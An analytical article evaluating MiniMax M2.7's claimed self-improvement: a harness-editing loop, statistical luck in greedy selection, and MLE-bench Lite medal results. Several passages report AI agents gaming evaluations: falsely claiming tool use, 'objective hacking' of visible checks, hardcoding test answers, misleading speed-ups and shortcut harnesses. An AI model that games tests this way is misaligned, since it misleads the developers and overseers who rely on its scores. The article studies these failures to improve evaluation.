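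The table gives the upper limit for other amounts of waiting:

| Share of time spent waiting | 30% of human work removed | 50% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43 | 2.00 | No limit |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.33 |

If three-quarters of an experiment's time is spent waiting, even an agent that did all of the human work would make experiments only a third faster. MiniMax has not published the share of time spent waiting for M2.7, but it is unlikely to be small, since a single agent trajectory can take hours and a training run needs many of them.

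Researchers can run several experiments at once while they wait for results. An agent that halves the human work on each experiment could let the same team run twice as many, even though each still takes most of the time it did before. But twice as many experiments need about twice as much computing power, and MiniMax is short of it. In its post on M4, MiniMax complained of "persistent compute constraints" and wrote that reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30–40% of its research and development computing.

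An agent could also save more time than its share of the work suggests. Suppose a run crashes at seven in the evening, and a researcher finds the fault at nine the next morning and fixes it in half an hour. The team has lost 14.5 hours. An agent that starts the same repair immediately saves half an hour of human work but 14 hours of elapsed time. The formula leaves out these gaps, when neither people nor computers are making progress. MiniMax says its system speeds up the discovery of problems, which may be one of its main benefits, but the company has not published how long experiments take with and without the agent.

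Reinforcement learning experiments are also only part of making a model. If they take up a third of the time needed to produce a new version, and the agent makes them 1.33 times as fast, the whole process becomes about 1.09 times as fast, so a version that took 100 days would take about 92.

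## The 100-round loop that changed the coding harness

MiniMax's most specific example of M2.7 improving the software around a model is a run of more than 100 rounds on an internal coding harness, for which the company reports a 30% gain. MiniMax lists the steps and some of the changes that worked, but it omits most of the information needed to judge the gain.

### The procedure

Each round had six steps. Written as an algorithm, the process starts by running the existing harness on a set of test tasks and recording the score. M2.7 then repeats these steps:

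1. Read the trajectories of failed tasks and look for causes.
2. Plan a change to the harness.
3. Edit the harness's code.
4. Run the test tasks with the edited harness.
5. Compare the new score with the best score so far.
6. Keep the edit if the score is higher, and otherwise restore the previous version.

Suppose M2.7 finds in the trajectories that the online shop's agent often repeats the same useless edit. It adds a check for repetition and runs the tests again. If 104 of 200 tasks now succeed, up from 100, M2.7 keeps the check.

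The exact rule in step 6 is an assumption. MiniMax says only that M2.7 decided whether to "keep or revert changes", so it may also have kept an edit that left the score unchanged but saved time.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a study of such loops, defines their goal as

$$\max_{H} J(M,H)$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ is the harness and $J$ is the average score over all tasks of the intended kind. Only $H$ changes. Nobody can run all possible tasks, so in practice a loop raises the score on the tasks it has, and $J$ may rise by less or not at all.

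Because the improvements are in the harness, a person who downloads M2.7's weights and runs them in another harness does not get them.

The procedure is a greedy search over programs. It always continues from the best version so far, so it can get stuck when an improvement requires a change that lowers the score at first. For example, longer error messages might help the shop's agent only if the harness also shortens old ones to save space. If the longer messages lower the score on their own, the search rejects them and may never try the two changes together.

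The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), an earlier system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, avoids this by keeping an archive of many versions to build on. According to a survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a bug-repair benchmark, from 20% to 50%. A greedy variant reached 39.7%.

### Sampling settings

One improvement M2.7 found was a better combination of sampling settings, which control how software picks each token from the model's scores. The settings MiniMax names are temperature, frequency penalty and presence penalty.

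A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature determines how strongly the draw favours high scores:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $z_i$ is its score, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first token has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%.

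A low temperature makes an agent more predictable, which helps when one wrong character can break a program. It also makes the agent more likely to repeat an attempt that has already failed. A higher temperature makes the agent's attempts more varied but leads to more mistakes.

The two penalties lower the scores of tokens that the model has already used:

$$z_i'=z_i-\alpha_f\,c_i-\alpha_p\,u_i$$

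The new score $z_i'$ replaces $z_i$ in the temperature formula. Here $c_i$ is the number of times token $i$ has appeared so far, and $u_i$ is 1 if it has appeared and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty $\alpha_f therefore grows with every repetition, while the presence penalty $\alpha_p$ applies once.

Suppose the token with a score of 2 has appeared three times, the other token has not appeared, the frequency penalty is 0.2 and the presence penalty is 0.5. The first token's score falls to 2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9. At a temperature of 1, its probability drops from 73% to 47.5%.

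Penalties can stop a model from writing the same sentence over and over. But code has to repeat variable names and brackets, and a large penalty pushes the model away from the correct token. The best values depend on the model and the task, and testing different values is a reasonable way to find them.

This search hardly needs a language model. With ten values for each of three settings, there are 1,000 combinations, and a short conventional program could test all or a sample of them. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a similar objection to Karpathy's autoresearch, a similar loop from March 2026, which critics compared to AutoML, an older family of methods that search for good settings automatically. Karpathy replied that a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments, which the older methods could not. His reply applies better to M2.7's other two improvements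 than to its search for sampling settings.

MiniMax has not published the values M2.7 found. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists 1.0 as the default temperature for the company's benchmark tests but does not link that setting to the loop.

### Workflow guidelines and loop detection

M2.7 also wrote more specific workflow guidelines, instructions that the model reads before or during a task. MiniMax does not quote any. A guideline for the shop's agent might be to reproduce the crash before editing anything and to run all the order tests afterwards. Such a rule uses few tokens and would help with most bugs.

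Guidelines can also be too specific. If many test tasks happened to involve dates, M2.7 might add an instruction to check for leap years first. The score would rise, but the instruction would waste time on almost all other tasks.

The third improvement was loop detection. A harness with this feature typically keeps a list of the agent's recent actions and their results. If the agent runs the same command three times and gets the same error each time, the harness can either prompt it to try something else or end the attempt. MiniMax has not described its own version.

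*HarnessPro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that also uses agents to rewrite a harness. One of the resulting harnesses limits the number of tool calls. After 14 calls on a standard terminal task, the agent gets a reminder to avoid redundant checks. After 26 it gets an instruction to finish and verify its work, and after 44 the harness blocks further calls.

These are all familiar engineering measures. M2.7's contribution was to choose, write and test them without human help. MiniMax lists loop detection among the gains, which suggests that the original harness had little or no protection against repetition. That would have left easy improvements to find.

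### What the 30% could mean

MiniMax calls the result a "30% performance improvement on internal evaluation sets". It gives no starting score, and it does not say whether 30% is a relative gain or a rise of 30 percentage points. If performance means the share of tasks passed, the two readings differ widely:

| Pass rate before | After a relative gain of 30% | After a rise of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
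| 20% | 26% | 50% |
| 40% | 52% | 70% |
| 60% | 78% | 90% |

The relative reading is more plausible. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring version of HarnessPro raised the pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repairs in real software projects, from 59.0% to 80.7%, a gain of 21.7 points, or 37% in relative terms. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of jobs in a computer terminal, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 80.8%, a relative gain of 16%. Pan and colleagues measured both on tasks that the system had not used to improve the harness. A relative gain of 30% would therefore be large but not extraordinary, while a rise of 30 points would be well above either result.

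It is also unclear which model improved. The launch post describes M2.7 optimising "a model's programming performance" but doesn't specify the model, which could have been M2.7 itself, an earlier version or a smaller model. The technical report doesn't mention this model and describes the task as optimising "an internal programming scaffold".

The identity of the model matters because a harness that helps one model may not help another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the same harness could raise one model's pass rate and lower another's. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below two others, probably because it did not let the model continue when a response reached the length limit. Of the 34 attempts where this happened, 33 failed. A model that writes shorter responses would rarely reach the limit, so it would benefit little from a fix.

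MiniMax also does not say how many tasks were in the tests or how often it ran each one, and it reports no results on held-out tasks, which are kept out of the loop and used only to check the final harness. If MiniMax's internal harness built these tests, as it does for other internal tasks, models may have helped write the tests as well as improve the harness being tested.

MiniMax also does not say how much compute each version of the harness used. A harness that lets the agent work twice as long may solve more tasks without being better designed.

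### How chance can produce a gain

A loop that tries many changes and keeps the one that scores best can show an improvement even if none of the changes helps. Because an agent's tokens are sampled randomly, it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. With enough attempts, one will score higher by chance.

Suppose the test set has 200 tasks, the harness's true pass rate is 50%, and M2.7 makes 100 useless changes. The score of a single run typically varies around 50% by

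$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}=0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. This is the standard deviation. The highest of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. The best version will therefore appear to pass about 59% of the tasks, a gain of 9 points, or 18% in relative terms. If someone ran that version again, its expected score would be 50%.

The loop would also seem to make steady progress. The first useless change has a one-in-two chance of beating the original score, the second has a one-in-three chance of setting a new record, and so on. Over 100 rounds, these chances add up to about four expected records, so the log would probably contain several "improvements" spread over the run.

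The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- None of the changes alters the true pass rate.
- Every task has a 50% chance of success in every run.
- Outcomes are independent between tasks and between rounds.
- M2.7 runs each version once on the same 200 tasks and reports the highest score.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which reduces the effect. If the agent passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but the gain from luck shrinks to about 5 points. Running each version several times and averaging the scores reduces it further.

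A smaller test set increases the apparent gain from luck. With 50 tasks and the original assumptions, the best of 100 useless versions would look about 18 points better, a relative gain of 35%. A lower pass rate also makes the relative gain larger. With 200 tasks and a true pass rate of 20%, luck would add about 7 points, also a relative gain of 35%.

So chance alone could produce a figure as high as MiniMax's if the test set was small or the starting score was low. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since loop detection and better instructions probably help. But nobody outside MiniMax can tell how much of the gain was luck without the number of tasks and a second measurement.

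*Build, Don't Play* (2026), a paper on AI agents that developed a player for the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds, reports a case of this. The best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random games used to select it, but on new games it was 0.7 points worse than before. The developers then added a check against such false gains.

Repeating the test on the same tasks can show whether a gain was luck, but it can't reveal overfitting, where a change helps only because it suits those particular tasks. For example, if many of the tasks involve date errors, an instruction to check for leap years would raise the score every time. Testing on new tasks is the only way to find out how narrow the gain is.

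### Similar loops and what they hid

Other developers of such loops have published more about their tests. Several hid part of the evaluation from the agent, and their results show that an agent can easily raise its score without doing what the developers wanted.

In one experiment with the *Darwin Godel Machine*, the agent had to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. Evaluation code placed hidden markers in genuine tool output to detect imitations in the model's own text. One version of the agent made fewer false claims and scored 1.67 out of 2. In another case, the agent scored highly without solving the problem. The developers call this objective hacking and found it more often when the agent could see the checking code.

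*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) uses a simpler design. An agent edits one file, the training code for a small language model. It trains the model for five minutes, measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on, and keeps or discards the edit. It can run about 100 experiments a night. The agent may not change the file that computes the score, but it sees the score after every experiment, and there is no separate final test.

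In one run, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Kahn reports that Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This was a useful check because the search had not used the larger model. But the loop could also keep a change that helped only by luck. In a Hacker News discussion started by simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last "kept improvement" in Karpathy's plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137, which only affects which random numbers the training run uses.

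*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of loop with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to write a program that recognises verses of the Quran in speech-recognition transcripts. Each made three attempts, and a lower score was better. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, but Codex achieved its score largely by writing the answers to individual test items into its program. Its three programs each contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

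For a second study, the researchers added a held-out test and told both agents about it, stopped showing the expected answers when a program failed, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, though the study does not show which change was responsible. On the unseen recordings, Codex's program still did better at finding and separating the verses, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121. The agent that had memorised answers had also written the better general method, and the original score did not distinguish between the two.

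*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with hidden scores built into its loop. One agent rewrites the code of another, which works on programming and machine-learning tasks within a fixed budget and sees a public score for its attempts. The system then keeps or discards the rewrite based on a private score, calculated on data the second agent never sees. The fixed budget prevents a rewrite from winning by using more computing.

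Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself, since 99 useless rewrites would produce about four new record scores by luck, and two further runs kept only two and four. The results on four benchmarks that had no influence on the selection are more convincing. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' version on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the loop.

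Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the agents cheated. They asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, measured each program in isolation, and then put it into a real training run to see whether the speed-up survived. The original agent produced misleading gains in 55% of 38 cases, the engineers' agent in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. The final agent produced about nine fewer misleading gains than the original, but only about three fewer than the engineers' agent, and that smaller gap could easily be chance.

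HarnessPro splits its tasks into three groups. Its agents study failures on 10 training tasks, choose between versions on a validation set, and run the test set only after the search ends. The search never uses the official tests. A model writes substitutes, because Pan and colleagues found that models were too generous when asked to judge the work directly. Direct judgement caught 41.7% of failures, while the substitute tests caught 83.3%. The final official test is important because the substitutes still missed one failure in six.

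The table compares these systems with M2.7's loop:

| System | What the agent changes | Hidden from the agent | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7's loop | An internal coding harness | Not stated | 30% gain on internal tests |
| *Darwin Godel Machine* | Its own code | The checking code, in the experiment on false tool use | SWE-bench from 20% to 50% |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | Nothing during the search | 11% faster training of a larger model |
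| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | Four outside benchmarks; the agent being rewritten also cannot see its private scores | Private grade from 0.703 to 0.778 |
| HarnessPro | A coding harness | Official tests, validation tasks and test tasks | SWE-Bench Pro from 59.0% to 80.7% |

An agent can also cheat by changing the measurement, for example by making the code print a better score. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) prevented this by measuring every score outside the code that the agent could edit. MiniMax does not say whether M2.7 could edit the evaluation code along with the harness. Nothing suggests that it cheated in this way, but outsiders cannot check because MiniMax has published neither the code nor the final harness.

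### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (October 2026), Ding, Lu and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gain from such loops is real. They gave the original harness as much computing as the improved one used, to see how much of the gain that alone could explain. They also removed any shortcuts they found in the improved harness and recorded how far the score fell. The gain left after subtracting both effects is the most that a better design could explain.

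They found clear gains in 21 of 25 combinations of model, task and method. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computing another 14%. In the most extreme case, a harness for doing household chores in a simulated home grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached a success rate of 100%, but it no longer used the language model. It relied on fixed rules and a table of where 47 kinds of object were likely to be.

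Results were better for coding than for the other subjects. Of the five combinations that improved on SWE-bench, four contained no detectable shortcuts, and shortcuts explained 23% of the gain in the fifth. Real software projects vary more than a simulated home, so fixed answers are harder to find. Yet two of these five harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the others, the loop produced no gain on SWE-bench.

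*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a harness loop with the simplest alternative, letting the agent try each task several times. Neither method had an answer key. Five rounds of the loop scored 67.4% on a terminal benchmark, slightly below the original harness at 68.2%. Five separate attempts, from which the model picked the one it thought best, scored 72.3%.

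This comparison is somewhat unfair to the loop. A company pays for an improved harness once and can then use it for millions of tasks, whereas five attempts cost five times as much on every task. Five rounds are also far fewer than M2.7's 100. More rounds give a loop more chances to find good changes, but also more chances to keep changes that scored well by luck.

In other experiments, the gains did carry over, at least to similar work. In *ModularRSI* (2026), harnesses developed on terminal tasks also improved results on software repairs, and vice versa. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that a harness developed on three tasks raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks, 0.06 on related ones and 0.03 with a different model, but brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

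M2.7's three improvements probably differ in the same way. Loop detection should help on almost any long task, because repeating a failed command wastes time whatever the subject. The best sampling settings depend on the model, so MiniMax would have to search for them again after each release. The workflow guidelines could be general advice or hints that fit the internal tests, and MiniMax would have to publish their text or a held-out score to show which.

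## The machine-learning competition test

MiniMax's fourth claim is that M2.7 reached medal standard in 66.6% of its attempts at 22 machine-learning competitions. In its technical report, the company calls this "the most direct evidence" for self-evolution. This result is easier to judge than the 30% gain from the coding loop, because the competitions come from a public benchmark, MLE-bench Lite, and the final grade depends on answers the agent does not have.

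### How an entry earns a medal

Kaggle is a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents. It rated 22 of them as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding the time needed to train models. These 22 make up MLE-bench Lite.

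The benchmark compares an agent's entry with the final leaderboard of the original competition and awards the medal that a human team with the same score would have received. Kaggle's thresholds depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
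| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, an entry must finish 150th or better for bronze and 13th or better for gold. With 90 teams, 36th place is enough for bronze. The medal rate is the share of attempts that earn any medal, so a bronze counts as much as a gold.

### One competition: bird calls

In MLSP 2013 Birds, one of the 22 competitions, entrants identify the birds in audio recordings. The original competition had 322 recordings with answers and 323 without. Kaggle often keeps test answers private, so Chan and colleagues set aside a fifth of the 322, about 64 recordings, as a new test set. The agent receives the rest and the competition's description.

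It then has to write code that trains a model, run that model on the test recordings and save the predictions in a file. The agent can use a tool to check whether the file has the right format, but not how well it scores. To measure its progress, the agent has to hold back some of its labelled recordings as a validation set. It may not fill in predictions from its own knowledge or look at other people's solutions.

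In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a run on this competition by a model they had trained for such work. Entries are scored on the chance that they rank a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect entry scores 1. The model started with simple measurements of the sound and a standard decision-tree program, and scored 0.58. It then switched to a neural network already trained to recognize many kinds of sound, replaced that with a second one, retrained it on the bird calls, and averaged several saved versions. The final score was 0.964.

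Both of those networks appeared years after 2013. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents can use newer technology than most of their human competitors, so a medal does not show that an agent would have beaten them with the tools available at the time.

### MiniMax's set-up

MiniMax gave M2.7 a single A30, a mid-range data-centre graphics card, and 24 hours for each competition. The agent could use a command line and search the web. MiniMax ran the whole set three times, for a total of up to 1,584 hours of computing on one card.

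The harness had three parts: short-term memory, self-feedback and self-optimisation. After each round, the agent wrote a memory file, criticised its own result and suggested directions for the next round. In the bird competition, the agent might note in the file that the decision-tree program did badly on the validation set because it had no prior knowledge of sound, and propose a network that has some. The next round would start from that note. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* mentions hundreds of such rounds.

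MiniMax's staff probably designed this harness and had a model write the code, so the cycle of notes, criticism and planning was most likely their idea.

As in the coding loop, M2.7's weights stay fixed during a run, while the competition entry and the notes that guide it improve. The only model trained is a much smaller one, such as the bird classifier. When MiniMax writes that M2.7 debugs "its own training scaffold", it probably means the code that trains these small models.

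The name "short-term memory" also suggests that the notes do not carry over from one competition to the next. Carrying notes over can make a large difference. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes a system that scored 40.9% on Lite in a single pass with no stored skills, and 77.3% over a longer campaign in which it accumulated skills.

For the final grade, MiniMax ran the version with the best validation score on the test set. An agent that tries hundreds of versions on one validation set will favour some that scored well by luck, as the coding loop could. But that luck does not carry over to the test set, so it does not inflate the medal rate.

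### The results

M2.7's best run won 15 medals in 22 competitions, or 68.2%, with nine gold, five silver and one bronze. The three-run average of 66.6% fits 44 medals in 66 attempts, so the other two runs must have won 29 between them. If neither won more than 15, they won 15 and 14.

MiniMax published only percentages for the other models, but nearly all of them also match a whole number of medals in 66 attempts:

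| Model | Average medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 47 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 66.6% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.6% | 44 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% | 34 |
| MiniMax M2 | About 40% | 26 or 27 |

The launch post placed M2.7 second only to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It left out Sonnet 4.6, which also did better.

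Training can explain the rise of nearly 27 points from M2 to M2.7. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax added new kinds of task to the training data in several areas, including machine-learning engineering. Du and colleagues measured the effect of such training on a model with 35 billion weights, which initially scored 37.9% on Lite. General training as an agent raised this to 47.0%, imitation of good competition runs to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning on competitions to 72.7%.

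MiniMax also reports that M2.7's medal rate rose steadily during a run. This shows that the agent used its time productively, but not that its notes and self-criticism helped, because more attempts raise the medal rate even without them. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt, and at least one medal in 34.1% with eight attempts, without any information carried over between them. To measure what the notes contribute, MiniMax would have to run M2.7 for the same 24 hours without them, and it has published no such comparison.

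Other agents make much of their progress early. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports on an agent that won medals in 54 of the 75 competitions over three runs, 35 of them within the first four hours. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize MLE Agents*, tested six models working alone and found that their responses were 30% to 45% shorter in hours three to five than in the first two hours, and their gains were smaller. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents were thinking less about each step.

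### What 22 competitions can distinguish

One medal is worth 4.5 percentage points in one run and 1.5 points in an average of three runs. GPT-5.4's lead over M2.7 is three medals in 66 attempts.

The benchmark's software page, OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, asks developers to run every competition at least three times and to report a standard error, which shows how far an average is likely to be off by chance. MiniMax ran the three trials but gave no standard error. An invented model with a similar score gives an idea of its size. Suppose the model always wins a medal in 12 competitions, never in five, and half the time in the other five. It averages 14.5 medals, or 65.9%. The number of medals in one run then has a standard deviation of

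$$\sqrt{5\times0.5\times0.5}=1.12$$

which is 5.1 percentage points. An average of three runs has a standard error of 5.1/√3, or 2.9 points, and the difference between two such models has one of about 4.1 points.

By this measure, M2.7's gap to GPT-5.4 is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Its gap to Opus 4.6 is a little over two standard errors, so Opus is probably better. Its lead over M2.5 is nearly four, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

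These figures apply only to the same 22 competitions. If the invented model's score is used to estimate how it would do on other competitions of this kind, the standard error is about 9 points, because a different selection might include more competitions that it always wins or always loses.

Medals are also a crude measure. In one Lite competition, entrants identify cacti in aerial photographs, and 150 teams share a perfect score. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that a score of 0.99996 out of 1 wins no medal there, although it beats almost 88% of the field. The study therefore bases its conclusions on agents' average leaderboard position. In one of its comparisons, the agent with twice as many golds ranked lower on average.

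OpenAI lists faults in several Lite competitions. In three, the best and mid-ranked teams have almost the same score, so a tiny improvement can decide the medal. In a fourth, entrants predict whether a written request for a free pizza succeeded, but the data include a field for the giver's username that reveals the outcome. OpenAI says this competition should be dropped, but it still counts towards the published scores.

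### Old competitions and web search

All 22 competitions ended years before M2.7 came out, and the winners often explained their methods publicly. M2.7's training data may include those explanations.

Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-4o. The model did no better on competitions whose web pages it seemed to know well. When they rewrote the descriptions to hide where the tasks came from, its medal rate was 8.4%, against 8.5% with the original descriptions. They did not rule out subtler effects or claim that the result would hold for later models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared a newer agent's code with 1,350 human solutions to 30 competitions and found the pattern of overlap expected of independently written code.

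Such comparisons can detect copied code, but a remembered strategy is much harder to detect. An agent that recalls which kind of network won a bird competition can write all of its own code and still skip most of the search. *AgentGA* (2026) therefore advises treating scores on public Kaggle tasks as a measure of how a system performs with whatever it already knows, not of how well it solves each task from scratch. M2.7's results improved during its runs, so it probably did not write down complete solutions from memory, because those would have won medals in the first round.

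Web search is a more direct problem. The rules forbid agents to look at solutions online, but many are easy to find by searching. OpenAI provides one program that checks an agent's logs for rule-breaking and another that compares the agent's code with public solutions. MiniMax has not reported using either program or blocking Kaggle's pages. It also has not published the trajectories, so outsiders cannot check whether M2.7 found solutions online.

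### Whether the comparison was fair

MiniMax most likely ran the other companies' models in its own harness. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* says that all models shared the same harness on agent benchmarks unless otherwise noted, and it notes no exception for this one. The other models' scores are also consistent with three runs of 22 competitions.

Even a shared harness may suit some models better than others. Du and colleagues ran several models on Lite in two harnesses each. M3, which MiniMax released in June 2026, scored 68.2% in the researchers' harness and 54.5% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, scored lower in the researchers' harness (72.7%) than in Claude Code (77.3%). The difference for M3 is larger than M2.7's gap to GPT-5.4, and the difference for GLM-5.3 is about the same size. MiniMax built its harness to show what M2.7 could do, and Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 might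 have scored higher in the harnesses their makers designed for them.

The advantage of a special harness may also shrink as models get stronger. Li and colleagues used 16 tasks from the full benchmark to compare DeepSeek's own general harness with three that other researchers had built for these competitions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two of the three beat the general harness, and the better one scored 25.0% to its 16.7%. With the stronger V4.1-Flash, the general harness scored 77.1% and all three did worse, even though they had two to four times as long.

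### Scores in late 2026

The best results on Lite have risen a long way since 2024:

| System | Source | Time per competition | Medal rate on Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Chan and colleagues, October 2024 | 24 hours | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in the MLEvolve harness | OpenAI's leaderboard, February 2026 | 12 hours | 80.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax, March 2026 | 24 hours | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Du and colleagues, October 2026 | 12 hours | 77.3% |
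| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Li and colleagues, October 2026 | 6 hours | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, taking turns | Li and colleagues, October 2026 | 6 hours | 86.4% |

The rows differ in hardware, harness and date, so small differences between them mean little. *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its results with OpenAI's leaderboard for a similar reason. Some published figures do not measure the same thing. The highest score on the leaderboard in spring 2026, 90.9%, came from a system whose developers said it had used leaked test answers. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the developers could see the grades while they worked and counted the best result for each competition.

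M2.7 was therefore well behind the best specialised systems when it came out, and by October the model Du and colleagues trained had passed it with less than a sixth as many weights. The leading pair's 86.4% amounts to 19 of the 22 competitions, which leaves little room on Lite to tell the strongest agents apart. There is more room on the full set of 75, where Li and colleagues reached 78.2% and *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% with 48 hours per competition. Two years earlier, o1-preview scored 16.9% on the full set.

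Even the full set covers only part of AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that a Kaggle competition provides a clear problem, clean data and a measure of success, which researchers often have to work out for themselves.

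## M2.7's scores against Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares M2.7 on 23 benchmarks with M2.5 and four closed models from early 2026: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tie with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the machine-learning competitions is one of those results. MiniMax ran many of the tests itself and built seven of them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, made its own measurements in March 2026.

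### MiniMax's results

The table contains 14 of the 23 benchmarks. "Internal" marks those that MiniMax describes as its own. The scores are percentages, except for GDPval-AA, where MiniMax gives a converted rating.

| Benchmark | What it asks | M2.7 | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repair or extend real software projects | 56.2 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
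| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Do technical jobs in a computer terminal | 57.0 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| NL2Repo (internal) | Write a whole code project from a description | 39.8 | 26.6 | 43.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 |
| VIBE-Pro (internal) | Build a complete application | 55.6 | 54.2 | 55.6 | – | 41.0 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 77.8 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| GDPval-AA | Produce professional documents | 50.0 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 |
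| Toolathlon | Complete jobs with many different software tools | 46.3 | 38.3 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 48.8 |
| MM Claw (internal) | Act as an everyday personal assistant | 62.7 | 57.6 | 75.4 | 73.6 | 61.8 |
| Finance Modeling Pro (internal) | Build financial models in Excel | 57.0 | 33.8 | 69.0 | 75.3 | 35.6 |
| AIME 2026 | Solve problems from a school mathematics competition | 94.2 | 87.2 | 92.5 | 97.0 | 88.7 |
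| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 89.8 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 76.0 | 72.0 | 53.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Answer very hard expert questions | 28.0 | 19.0 | 36.7 | 41.6 | 44.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects | 81.8 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 91.2 |

M2.7 beats M2.5 on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro. The gains range from 0.8 points on SWE-bench Pro to 23.2 on Finance Modeling Pro, and three of the five largest are in office work. M2.7 scores highest of all the models on only one of the 23 benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench, which tests code repairs in several programming languages. MiniMax has no Gemini score for that benchmark.

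### SWE-bench Pro

In SWE-bench Pro, an agent receives the code of a real software project and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. The agent edits the files, and the attempt counts only if the tests for that task then pass.

MiniMax put this benchmark first in its launch post, describing M2.7's 56.22% as close to Opus's best level and equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The comparison with Opus is fair, since the gap is only 1.1 points. But the benchmark hardly separates the models in the table, which all score between 54.2% and 57.7%, including the earlier M2.5.

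Chance could account for much of the difference. Suppose the test has 700 tasks, and only one of two equally good models solves the task in 140 of them. Each of those 140 is then like a coin toss, so one model's lead over the other typically varies by √140, or about 12 tasks, which is 1.7 percentage points. M2.7's gaps to the other models in the table range from 0.8 to 2.0 points. MiniMax averaged four runs per model, which makes the scores somewhat steadier than in this example.

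The 30% improvement from the 100-round loop applies to an internal harness. On SWE-bench Pro, M2.5 and M2.7 both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and M2.7's new weights raised the score by less than one point.

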